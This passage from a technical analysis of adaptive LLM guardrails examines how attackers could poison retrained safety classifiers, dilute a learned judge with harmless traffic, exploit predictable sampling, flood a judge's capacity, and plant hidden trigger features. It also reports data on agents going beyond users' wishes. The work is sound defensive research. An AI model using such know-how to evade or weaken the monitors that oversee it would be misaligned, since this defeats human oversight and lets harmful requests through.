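If the operator sets the threshold using benign prompts that no attacker can add to or alter, $m$ is zero and live traffic can't move the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, a clean stored reference brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This repair needed no new labels, only one pass of the stored prompts through the updated model. But it controls only false alarms. In the case with the largest shift, the probe flagged 35% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared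 with 40% before the model update.

Sample size still matters. With 1,000 clean prompts and a 1% target, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so rates of 0.7% or 1.3% would be fairly common. A sample of 10,000 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.1 points.

The greater drawback is that a fixed reference doesn't follow genuine drift, so it works only while the stored prompts resemble what legitimate users send. To let the threshold adapt, an operator has to refresh the reference, and each refresh gives attackers a chance to poison it unless the new prompts come from a controlled source, such as paid testers or long-standing customers who can each contribute only a limited number. A compromise is to calculate one threshold from live traffic and another from the clean set, and to investigate before accepting a live threshold that is much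 higher than the clean one.

Stored harmful prompts provide a more direct test. Shire and Kim call these prompts canaries and kept 47 to 99 of them for each of three categories of harm. They tested the canaries against a different attack, in which someone tampers with the model update itself. The canaries revealed all eight cases where detection of the targeted category had fallen by at least ten points, both at the old threshold and after the threshold was reset. They should also reveal a poisoned threshold, since a fall in detection from 40% to 1% would be obvious even with 50 prompts. Canaries protect only the categories they cover, and only while the attacker doesn't know which prompts they are.

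## How poisoned examples enter guardrails that retrain on traffic

Resetting a threshold changes how high a request must score before the guardrail flags it, but retraining changes the scores themselves. A guardrail that retrains on traffic usually does so in stages, and an outsider has some influence over most of them.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Software or staff pick requests worth learning from | Which requests arrive and how unusual they look |
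| Labelling | A person, a stronger model or the guardrail itself marks each request as harmful or harmless | User reports, if the operator relies on them |
| Expansion | A language model writes variants of each example | The text that the model imitates |
| Training | The guardrail learns from the examples | The mix of examples |
| Acceptance test | The operator tests the new version before release | The test set, if it comes from live traffic |

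Someone who sends only harmless requests mainly affects which examples are selected and in what mix. If they also send real attacks, they can affect the expansion stage, where one input can become many.

### How one example becomes many

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accept that no guardrail will stop every jailbreak and aim to block each new kind soon after it first succeeds. They assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, perhaps through a review too slow to run before the answer goes out. A language model then writes imitations of that jailbreak with other harmful goals, and the operator trains the guardrail on these together with ordinary queries.

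The method was tested on six kinds of jailbreak, with 1,000 attempted imitations of each. The best version fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 2. Given one example of each kind, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15, while refusing only slightly more ordinary queries. Generating more imitations improved this version much more than using a more capable model to write them, which gave only modest gains.

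Expansion also gives each selected example a lot of weight. If there is one example of each of six kinds, each one shapes about a sixth of the harmful training data.

### What a few crafted jailbreaks can do

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve by getting a few crafted jailbreaks into this process. They report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards, but they attacked their own reconstruction, with Llama Guard 4 as the guardrail and Google's Gemini models writing variants of each jailbreak. The training set had 3,000 harmless queries and 3,000 variants of about 900 jailbreaks, or about three per jailbreak, so 18 crafted jailbreaks were enough to supply 1% of the set.

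At that level, the attacker could make the guardrail much less useful on a chosen subject. After poisoning aimed at professional law, the guardrail wrongly flagged 98% of harmless law questions. The average across five targeted subjects was 78%, compared with about 5% for other subjects. The paper's results for ordinary queries in general are less firm because its figures are hard to reconcile. The introduction gives up to 88% with 1% poisoning, while a later chart gives 39% to 50% with 5%.

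The attacker could also leave a hidden weakness that let harmful requests pass if they contained a feature the attacker had chosen in advance. Up to 96% of plainly worded harmful requests with that feature passed. Results for disguised requests varied more, from 0% to 66% in one test, depending on the disguise.

Expansion reduces the number of inputs an attacker needs, but poisoning can also work without it. When Huang and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the training set, also at 1%, the guardrail still missed 62% to 63% of the plain harmful requests and at least 94% of the disguised ones. Their expansion step produced only about three variants per jailbreak. At Peng and colleagues' ratio, a single crafted jailbreak might have far more influence, if the extra variants carried the poison as reliably.

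Each input the attacker crafts must still count as a harmful jailbreak, because a separate judge checks it before it enters the process. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of selected data can steer a retrained guardrail, but it doesn't show that harmless traffic can.

Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, a language model that screened jailbreaks before expansion, missed about 10% of the crafted ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 attempts to get 18 through, although the 157 caught would alert an operator who looked at them. The second defence, writing the variants with a model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input, was more effective. In the professional-law test, it reduced the share of harmless questions wrongly flagged from 98% to zero. But the crafted inputs followed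 fixed templates, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better.

### What harmless examples can do on their own

Harmless requests reach the training set most easily when a guardrail learns from all its traffic, like the detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week on its own classifications. If the labels are correct, an attacker can change only the mix of examples.

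Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each request is an attack and blocks anything above 50%. An attacker sends two typical harmless requests for every request the guardrail normally receives, and the operator retrains the classifier on all the traffic. Attacks' share of the training data falls to a third of what it was, so a well-calibrated classifier divides the odds of an attack by about three for every request. This mainly helps borderline attacks. A request that used to score 60% now scores 33% and passes, while one that used to score 99% now scores 97% and is still blocked.

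An operator can keep extra harmless requests from making attacks rarer in training by fixing the proportions of harmful and harmless examples. Huang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each, and Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training to keep the refusal rate unchanged. An attacker can still use the extra requests to fill the harmless half with chosen content. With two added requests for every ordinary one, the attacker would write two thirds of a random harmless sample.

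That could make features of a later attack look familiar, as in Barreno and colleagues' spam example. Both Rapid Response experiments avoided this by taking their harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But such a collection doesn't follow drift, and neither does a fixed reference for a threshold.

### Human confirmation before retraining

Sangfor's guardrail relies on people at the selection stage. Since April 2026, the company has updated it mainly through a system that Ming and colleagues call Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). A round of retraining starts only after Sangfor's security team confirms that the guardrail fails to catch a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harm.

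To help the team find new categories, software measures how far each live conversation lies from its ten nearest training examples, keeps the most unusual conversations and groups similar ones together. The reviewers see a group only if it has at least 30 conversations. They then decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

Language models turn the confirmed evidence into about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. After checking the labels, the system rebalances the batch by running the current guardrail eight times on each example and keeping every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is uncertain about. It keeps only some of the easy examples, at a higher rate for whichever label the guardrail already handles better. In the round on requests for help with gambling, this selection achieved an F1 score of 98.6, compared with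 97.3 for the full batch, with about a third fewer examples. Reversing the two rates reduced the score to 94.0.

Ming and colleagues followed six rounds of updates between April and June 2026. F1 scores rose from 52 to 99 for gambling requests and from 22 to 99 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the older manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The security team took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data. Scores on six general safety benchmarks changed little. The main test sets came from the company's own traffic, but the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks reproduced from three published papers.

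Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation keeps the process hard to poison. They don't report testing this, but it's plausible for harmless traffic. Reviewers who see 30 harmless requests should conclude that they are harmless, so no retraining follows. An attacker could still use up the reviewers' time by sending unusual requests. A hundred groups of 30 would take only 3,000 requests, and a tired team might approve something it shouldn't or miss a real threat.

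Rebalancing doesn't protect against poisoning and might make it worse. If a mislabeled example gets past the earlier checks, the current guardrail's output will probably differ from the label, so the system will treat the example as one of the guardrail's mistakes and keep it.

The release rule also lets small losses add up. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one, but the system compares it only with the previous version. A guardrail could lose 4 points on an earlier threat in each of six rounds, 24 in total, and still pass every time. This didn't happen at Sangfor, where the score on the first new threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five rounds. Comparing each version with the best earlier score on each threat would limit the total loss to 5 points.

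### Rules drawn from user reports

Guardrails that learn rules instead of new weights face a similar problem. *LiSA* draws broad rules from user reports and adds a rule to the guardrail's prompt only once its cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy reaches 55%. A rule that no report contradicts needs five confirmations to reach that threshold. With one contradiction it needs about seven, and with five it needs about 15.

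In simulated deployments of five to ten days, the system received a corrected label for each mistake. The researchers flipped some of these labels at random to imitate unreliable users. The table gives the final F1 scores, averaged over three benchmarks. The comparison system also turns reports into broad rules, but it has no evidence requirement and no narrower rules for when similar cases have different labels.

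| Labels flipped | *LiSA* | Broad rules only | Fixed guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.818 |
| 10% | 0.933 | 0.882 | 0.818 |
| 20% | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.818 |

The evidence requirement accounts for much of this robustness. Without it, *LiSA*'s score with 20% of labels flipped fell to 0.854.

But random noise is a poor model of an attacker. If each report independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, five reports on the same subject will all be wrong about one time in 3,000, whereas an attacker can file five false reports deliberately. *LiSA* acknowledges that live reports may be correlated or systematically noisy, and its simulation included neither kind of error.

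An attacker could poison the guardrail without lying, by sending harmless requests that it wrongly refuses and accurately reporting those mistakes. Five such reports could put a broad permissive rule into effect, and that rule might also cover something harmful. *LiSA* creates narrower rules to limit this overreach, but only where it has seen both harmful and harmless cases. These narrower rules don't have to meet the evidence requirement, so even one misleading report in a sensitive area can influence the guardrail's prompt.

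The operator can raise the requirement for permissive rules from 55% to, for example, 90%, at which a rule would need 28 uncontradicted reports. That would slow an attacker down, but more evidence doesn't necessarily make a rule safer. *WAPP* found that the confidence scores for its firewall rules mainly reflected the amount of supporting evidence, not whether the rules were safe, and concluded that operators need to test rules before enforcing them.

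### Limits on each source

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Uber that combines several controls. Its classifier reads a list of what an AI agent should and shouldn't handle, and the operator normally improves the guardrail by editing that list. On the paper's own benchmark, adding a list of permitted uses reduced the share of unwanted messages that got through from 25.0% to 9.9%. Revising the list after studying the errors reduced that share to 4.7%. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

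Reviewers may expand this list when legitimate requests fall outside it, so an attacker could send many harmless requests of one kind to make an expansion look worthwhile. Pal and colleagues limit how many examples the system samples from each source so that one person can't dominate the evidence. They also remove duplicates and record where examples came from, but they don't measure how much these safeguards help.

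Per-source limits work much better against dilution, which requires a large share of the sample, than against attacks that need only a few selected examples. Suppose 10,000 ordinary accounts each contribute one example. Without a limit, an attacker could supply two thirds of the sample by sending 20,000 requests from one account. With a limit of one example per account, the attacker would need 20,000 accounts to supply the same share, but only about 100 to supply 1%. The 18 crafted jailbreaks in *Rapid Poison* could come from 18 accounts.

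They also work only if the operator can tell sources apart. One person may control many accounts, and thousands of legitimate users may share a company's network address. *WAPP* describes a filter that combines the number and variety of sources with five other signals, including whether the existing firewall had flagged a request. In a test where about 10% of the training records were poisoned, the filter raised a resilience score from 53% to 90%. The score combines the share of attacks the firewall lets through with the share of its rules that accept at least one attack. However, the poisoned records in that test contained malicious inputs that the filter could detect. Harmless requests from many accounts would be harder to separate from ordinary use.

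### Held-out tests and separate approval

At Uber, the software that proposes a change to the list can't alter labels, approve its own proposal or change the live guardrail. It learns from one set of examples, and the operator tests its proposal on others. Similar examples and variants from the same attack campaign stay in the same set, so the system can't learn from one variant and then pass a test on another. The tests cover clear cases written in advance, known attacks and examples from live traffic. A person must approve every change before it takes effect. The new version then runs beside the old one without affecting users before going live for a limited share of traffic.

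Separating the proposal of a guardrail change from its approval helps against attacks made up of harmless requests, because the reviewer examines the change itself. Someone reviewing the requests one by one would correctly mark each as harmless, but a reviewer who reads the proposed new wording may notice that it also permits something dangerous.

Held-out tests can catch what the reviewer misses, but only if they contain the right cases. If 1% of the harmless prompts in a test concern professional law, a guardrail that wrongly flags 98% of those prompts raises the overall false-alarm rate by only about one percentage point. A hidden weakness is harder to find. If the feature that triggers it appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 harmful prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one prompt with that feature. The poisoned guardrails in *Rapid Poison* reached at least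 90% accuracy for every type of jailbreak on a validation set, so that kind of test wouldn't have stopped their release.

An attacker can also distort a guardrail's test results if the test examples come from live traffic. If two thirds of the legitimate examples are the attacker's easy, harmless requests, a guardrail that wrongly blocks 3% of ordinary users' requests will appear to block only 1%. Limiting how many examples each source can contribute makes this harder, and test cases written in advance aren't affected. An operator could also report results separately for each subject and type of user, which would reveal a problem with professional law requests even if the overall average looked normal.

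### Evidence from live systems and related research

Huang and colleagues, Ming and colleagues, and Pal and colleagues all discuss guardrails in production, but none reports an outsider poisoning a live guardrail through its updates. This offers little reassurance, because an operator might never notice a weakness that appears only in requests containing a rare feature.

Research on AI agents gives some reason to treat harmless inputs as a possible risk. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers, mainly about agents that update their own memory, skills or weights. It concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the situation where it was valid. It also cites research in which experience from benign tasks made web-based and embodied agents less safe. Guardrails have a narrower job than agents, so the effect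 may not be the same size in them.

Chen and colleagues found much less evidence on repairing the later effects of a bad update, or on testing a system again once it resumes learning. The same issue arises with SESG, which trains each version from the original base model on all the examples it has kept so far. An operator who notices a poisoned batch immediately can return to the previous version. If they notice it three rounds later, every version trained since the batch was added has learned from it, so they have to remove the batch and train again.

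## Reward floors and checks that always run

An operator could try to stop harmless traffic from switching off a check by setting a lower limit in the learner. Such a limit could be called a "reward floor", but the term has no settled meaning, and research on guardrails doesn't appear to use it. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) uses "floor" for a misleading evaluation baseline, the harm done by the best single model in a pool when someone picks that model with hindsight. In bandit theory, *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) studies conservative exploration, in which a learner must keep its expected total reward at or above a set share of what a default action would have earned.

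Conservative exploration does not protect a guardrail against dilution. Suppose the default is to run the judge on every request, and the learner's total reward must never fall below the default's. While an attacker sends 20,000 harmless requests, running the judge would reduce total reward by 200 units and skipping it would not reduce it at all, so a learner that skips builds up a lead of 200 units. When ordinary traffic returns, each skipped request reduces that lead by 0.02 units, so the learner can skip another 10,000 before it breaks the rule. The 2021 paper assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, but the attacker changes those averages.

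A guardrail's floor could set a minimum on the reward from each judge call, the judge's learned value, or how often the judge runs, and these have very different effects.

### A limit on each reward

If the operator cuts the penalty for a judge call that catches nothing from 0.01 to 0.002, the judge's average reward at 1% prevalence rises from 0.02 to about 0.028, and each harmless request subtracts only 0.002. The attacker then needs about 14 harmless requests per ordinary one, instead of two, to bring the average down to zero.

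A judge call still costs 0.01 units, but the limit in effect counts only a fifth of that in the learner's reward. This has the same effect on the learner's choices as raising the assumed harm of a missed attack from 10 units to 50. The learner therefore keeps the judge on until prevalence falls below about 0.07%, although below about 0.33% the judge costs more than the harm it prevents. At a prevalence of 0.1%, for example, 10,000 judge calls cost 100 units and prevent 30 units of harm, a net loss of 70 units, but the learner records a gain of about 10. An operator who thinks a missed attack does 50 units of harm should put that figure in the reward directly.

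The limit also helps less against a burst if the learner forgets. With a decay of 0.001 per request, the limit raises the number of harmless requests needed in a row from about 1,100 to about 2,700, an increase of about two and a half times. An attacker using a steady mixture needs seven times as many harmless requests.

### A limit on the learned value

The operator could leave the rewards alone and set a floor on the judge's average, so that the learner uses the average or the floor, whichever is higher. This is almost never useful for a greedy learner. Skipping the judge is worth 0, so with a floor above 0 the learner always runs the judge and has nothing left to decide. With a floor below 0, the learner still skips the judge as soon as the average turns negative, as it would without the floor. With a floor of exactly 0, the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties.

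Learners that explore do respond to a floor below 0. The UCB learner described earlier, with an exploration weight of 0.1, calls the judge again when the uncertainty bonus exceeds the judge's shortfall, and a floor keeps that shortfall small. With a floor of −0.002, the learner would send about 28,000 of 100,000 harmless requests to the judge, compared with about 4,500 without a floor. Once ordinary traffic returned, the median wait for the next catch would fall from 430,000 requests to about 10,000. The extra judge calls would cost about 235 units.

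Some learners choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the learned values. Under a common rule, the odds of running the judge are $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is the judge's learned value and $T$ controls how random the choice is. With $T = 0.002$, harmless traffic could push $v$ towards −0.01 and the share of requests that the judge checks towards 0.7%. A floor of −0.0044 on $v$ would keep that share at 10%. The floor acts as a minimum checking rate, but that rate changes whenever someone adjusts $T$, so it would be simpler to set the rate directly.

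### A minimum checking rate

With a minimum checking rate, the judge runs on a fixed share of requests, chosen at random, regardless of the learned policy. In the running example, detection is 90% with the judge always on and 60% with it off, so a 10% minimum guarantees only 63% detection.

The main gain is information, which a greedy learner otherwise stops getting once it drops the judge. Suppose 5% of requests become attacks. With the 10% minimum, the judge's first catch comes after an average of

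$$\frac{1}{0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.30} \approx 670$$

requests, and there is about a 5% chance of waiting for more than 2,000. The table shows what different minimum rates achieve when the learner would otherwise leave the judge off.

| Minimum checking rate | Attacks caught | Cost per 10,000 requests | Attacks sent by the time of the judge's first catch | Attacks missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
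| None | 60% | 0 | no catch | no limit |
| 1% | 60.3% | 1 unit | 333 | 132 |
| 10% | 63% | 10 units | 33 | 12 |
| 50% | 75% | 50 units | 7 | 2 |

The last two columns are averages and don't depend on how common attacks are. If only 1% of requests are attacks, the first catch takes about 3,300 requests instead of 670, but those still include about 33 attacks. A minimum checking rate is useful against a long campaign or many attackers at once. It does little to stop someone who needs only one attack to succeed, since it lowers the share of attacks that get through from 40% to 37%.

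One catch may also not be enough to restore the judge. The judge still reads 10% of the harmless requests after the learner has dropped it, so the attacker can keep lowering its average reward. Another 100,000 harmless requests would lead to 10,000 judge calls and put the judge's total reward 100 units below zero. At 1% prevalence and a 10% checking rate, it would take about 50,000 ordinary requests to bring the total back to zero. If the learner averaged only the latest 1,000 judge calls, the total could never fall more than 10 units below zero, and two catches would restore the judge after about 7,000 ordinary requests. But such a short memory also makes it easier for an attacker to get the judge dropped, so the operator may prefer to keep the random checks in a separate, short record and use a longer one for everyday decisions.

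The minimum also has to hold separately for each kind of request. If the operator requires only that the judge read 10% of all traffic, a contextual learner could meet the target by checking questions about the weather and never checking a request to delete files.

### Forced exploration and unpredictable sampling

Bandit theorists call this kind of rule forced exploration. *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2024) proposes an algorithm in which the learner normally picks the option with the highest average reward but also counts how many rounds each option has gone untried. When an option's count reaches a limit, the learner must try that option. The limit can be constant or grow over time. If it is $\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds, the learner tries a neglected option about 1,000 times in a million rounds. If the limit grows exponentially, the number of forced trials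 is of order $(\log T)^2$, or about 190 in a million rounds, ignoring constants. So few judge calls would more likely than not catch nothing.

Such sparse exploration makes sense when rewards never change. Qi and colleagues point out that a limit fixed at a small constant makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which theorists regard as a failure. For a guardrail, that regret comes from running the checks. It is at most 10 units per 10,000 requests for a 10% minimum, which an operator may be glad to accept. Qi and colleagues also explain that growing limits fail when rewards change because the limit eventually exceeds the number of rounds left. Forced exploration then stops, and the learner can miss the change. To prevent this, they restart the schedule at regular intervals and average only recent rewards.

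Their schedule follows fixed counts, which is fine when nobody is trying to avoid it but could be a serious weakness in a guardrail. If the judge runs on exactly every tenth request from an account, the account's owner can make every tenth request harmless. The judge still checks 10% of the traffic, but detection of that person's attacks falls back to 60% and, more importantly, the judge never receives an attack it could report. The timing is harder to predict on a busy service where all users share one count, but relying on that would be unwise.

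Random sampling removes the problem. If each request has its own 10% chance of a check, a user who notices that the last reply was slow learns nothing about the next one. Someone who repeats an attack ten times has a 35% chance of avoiding the judge every time. The ε-greedy rule, which Qi and colleagues compare with their method, also draws at random, but under one standard choice its exploration probability falls to 1% by the millionth round, so an operator would have to hold it constant. The guardrail should also make the draw after the request arrives, without using the request's text. If the text determined the draw, a request that escaped the judge once would escape it again.

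Some of these checks could run as audits after the reply is sent. Doing so would lose the extra three percentage points of detection, because an audit can't stop an attack that has already happened. But response times would no longer reveal which requests were judged, and the operator could use a slower, more accurate judge when traffic is low. Audits still need protection against dilution, for instance by sampling accounts instead of requests, as with verified rewards.

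### What a mandatory cheap check guarantees

With a 10% minimum rate, the guardrail catches 63% of attacks, and the lightweight check accounts for 60 of those 63 percentage points. That check runs on every request and the learner can't switch it off, so no amount of harmless traffic affects it unless its threshold adjusts to live traffic.

A mandatory check must also be impossible to bypass. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because the commands most capable of doing damage would otherwise never reach the classifier.

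In recent systems, a check on all traffic can take very little compute. The final version of the jailbreak defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe adds little work because it reads activations that the protected model has already computed. For example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. During a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries and used 3.5% of the compute of the previous generation. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

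Those results are impressive, but a detection rate holds only for attacks like those tested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also finds that probes use far less compute than language-model monitors, but reports that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. Three other studies measured how far a check's performance can fall. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested rules that match patterns in an AI agent's proposed actions. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, trained web-attack detectors, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran two kinds of automated jailbreak search against the same guard model.

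| Check | Missed in the easier test | Missed in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 174 pattern rules (Yang) | 6.1% of actions in a collection already used to patch the rules | 52.9% of actions in an unfamiliar area, mainly cloud and infrastructure |
| ModernBERT, a small trained classifier (Kisielewicz and colleagues) | almost none of one attack family when trained on it | 19% to 50% of the same requests when that family was held back |
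| Guard model with 8 billion parameters (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | 3% under the first search | 19% under the second |

In Yang's test, a change of subject was enough to make the rules less effective, although nobody was adapting attacks to them. The range for ModernBERT comes from ten training runs, so two copies trained on the same data can offer quite different protection against a new attack.

If the cheap check in the running example caught only 30% of a new type of attack instead of 60%, the guaranteed detection rate would also be 30%. If the judge still caught 75% of the attacks the cheap check missed, running it on every request would add 52.5 percentage points of detection instead of 30. With a 10% minimum rate, the judge would first catch one after about 19 attacks instead of 33. An operator therefore needs to measure the cheap check on attacks that weren't used to develop it, and shouldn't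 treat the guarantee as permanent.

Kisielewicz and colleagues found two commercial models that did well on attack families held back from the other detectors. The models sent at least 97.6% of every family on for closer examination when allowed to send on about 5% of benign requests. But the models' makers haven't disclosed the training data, which may include these well-known attacks. Both models also cost more than a probe. Running the less expensive one on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year and add roughly 0.3 seconds to each request.

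### Cascades in which the judge can only overrule

In the running example, the judge looks for attacks that the lightweight check missed. Many real systems do the reverse and run the heavier check only on what the lightweight one flags. Attacks that the lightweight check misses then get through, and the heavier check can let through more by wrongly clearing ones that were flagged.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show both effects. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday work and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A slower second stage reconsidered everything the first had blocked, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. These miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases, but misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, on 1,000 synthetic attempts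 to leak data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans, so users evidently need a low rate of false alarms. But an operator of such a cascade should plan for the 17% miss rate of the two stages together, not the first stage's 6.6%.

With this design, the effect of poisoning depends on how the guardrail handles flagged requests when the second stage is off. If it blocks them by default, a learner that drops the second stage makes the guardrail stricter, so harmless traffic could cause over-blocking but couldn't let more attacks through. If it passes them by default, dropping the second stage lets flagged attacks through, and the first stage protects nothing.

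The first stage also limits what the whole cascade can catch. When Kisielewicz and colleagues put a standard set of firewall rules in front of one of the commercial models, the model processed only about a fifth of the traffic, but the share of recent exploits that the system escalated fell from 98% to 73%.

### When two checks miss the same attacks

A cheap check and a judge are often assumed to fail independently, so that their miss rates multiply. In the running example, the cheap check misses 40% of attacks and the judge misses a quarter of those, which leaves 10%. For two checks that miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share that both miss as

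$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' failures.

Suppose the judge misses 25% of all attacks when tested alone. If the correlation $\rho$ is zero, the two checks together miss 10%, as before, and the judge adds 30 points of detection. If $\rho$ is 0.43, they miss about 19% and the judge adds about 21 points. If their misses overlap as much as these rates allow, the checks together miss 25% and the judge adds 15 points.

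Overlap also makes dilution easier, because a judge with fewer useful catches earns less credit to begin with. At a correlation of 0.43, the number of harmless requests needed per ordinary one falls from 2 to about 1.1, and at the greatest overlap to 0.5. It could therefore be surprisingly easy to make the guardrail stop using a judge that was chosen for overall accuracy without regard to what the lightweight check already catches.

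The 0.43 figure is the median correlation Yang found between pairs of language-model judges under a strict count, which doesn't treat handing an action to a human reviewer as catching it. Yang's collection contained 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Under a more lenient count, two judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. If their failures were independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1%, but the overlap was 5.2%, or 29 actions. The pattern rules and one judge had an overlap of 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

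A check's standalone accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the judges. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the dangerous actions still caught a few that groups of judges had let through. An operator choosing a mandatory lightweight check should therefore look at which of the judge's misses it catches.

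The results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are consistent with this. On jailbreak attempts, scores from its probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers, and the pair that included the probe stopped more attacks. The probe reads the protected model's internal activations while the external classifiers read text, so they plausibly detect different things.

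Alotaibi and Ahmed are more pessimistic. They tested seven quite different safeguards, including a guard model, probes and a filter for unusual text, against an attacker who searched for a way past each one. The harmful goals that got past one safeguard tended to get past the others too. Much of this overlap may exist because some goals are easier to achieve than others, since no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishably higher than the 0.62 between two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Combining the safeguards' separately measured miss rates underestimated how many attacks got past the whole set, wherever the test was precise enough to tell.

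These findings are compatible with Yang's, because nobody in that study adapted attacks to the checks. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and that an operator facing such an attacker shouldn't treat the near-independence as protection. An operator can calculate the joint miss rate by running one set of attacks through both checks, but should expect a determined attacker to get past both more often than that.

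### Why a mandatory check has to be cheap

The simplest protection against dilution would be to run the judge on every request. This is worthwhile at 1% prevalence, and it would leave attackers no learned value to push down. But the judge has limited capacity, and anyone who can send requests can use some of it.

Kisielewicz and colleagues estimated how many harmless requests per second it would take to fill an expensive second tier that handles ten per second. If the first stage sends on 5% of ordinary traffic, it takes about 200 ordinary requests per second. Genuine harmless requests that happened to resemble attacks filled the second tier at between 30 and 122 per second, depending on the first stage. Against one of the commercial models, harmless requests deliberately made to look unusual filled it at about 10 per second, because the model sent almost all of them on. Ordinary requests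 would fill it at that rate only if all of them went to the second tier.

The firewall rules and a simple word-fragment classifier resisted this better than the more sophisticated models, sending on at most 5% of the unusual requests. But a first stage that is hard to flood can still be a poor detector. The word-fragment classifier sent on only 3% of the attacks in one family it hadn't been trained on.

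A single input can also slow down a judge that reasons at length. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that content planted in material an AI agent reads could make reasoning guardrails generate 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and delay some agents by a far larger factor. Such content needn't ask for anything harmful, though it differs from ordinary harmless traffic.

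A limit on each reward also does more than slow dilution. If the learner penalizes the judge for the text it actually generates, an unusually long call would incur a penalty of 0.13 to 0.63 units instead of the usual 0.01. About 30 to 150 such calls would cancel the credit from 1,000 ordinary ones, while the same effect would take 2,000 plain harmless requests. If the operator limits the penalty to 0.01, a long call does no more damage to the judge's record than any other. Normal calls still incur the normal penalty, so the limit doesn't make the learner run the judge when that isn't worthwhile. It doesn't free up the judge's capacity, though.

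### Blocking or allowing when capacity runs out

When the judge is at capacity or fails to answer in time, the guardrail must either block the requests it can't judge (failing closed) or allow them (failing open). *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a guard that fails closed, so an error, a timeout or an invalid answer from the judge stops the agent's action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) leaves the choice to the operator, with one setting for a failed check and another for an exhausted checking budget. Zhou and colleagues found that a hard limit on how long the guardrail may reason doesn't solve the problem, because failing open at the limit can let attacks through and failing closed denies service to legitimate users.

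Suppose 10,000 ordinary requests arrive in an hour together with 30,000 harmless ones from an attacker, and the judge can read only 20,000. If it reads a random half, about 5,000 ordinary requests go unjudged, including 50 attacks. The lightweight check stops 30 of those. Failing open lets the other 20 through, which does 200 units of harm, while failing closed stops them but turns away about 4,950 legitimate requests. Failing closed is better only if refusing a legitimate request does less than about 0.04 units of harm, or one 250th of the harm from a missed attack.

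Refusing a request probably does more harm than that when a chatbot is answering everyday questions, but almost certainly not when an agent is about to delete a database, where a mistake could do thousands of times as much harm. It makes sense to fail closed for actions that users can't undo and fail open for most others, while still running the lightweight check on everything. In the running example, failing open can lower detection to the lightweight check's 60%, but no further.

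Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the judge deny service to everybody else. Operators who see thousands of legitimate requests refused may then loosen the guardrail, as in the spam example from Barreno and colleagues. Auto mode handles repeated blocks more gently by giving the agent the refusal and letting it look for a safer approach. The system stops and asks the user only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total.

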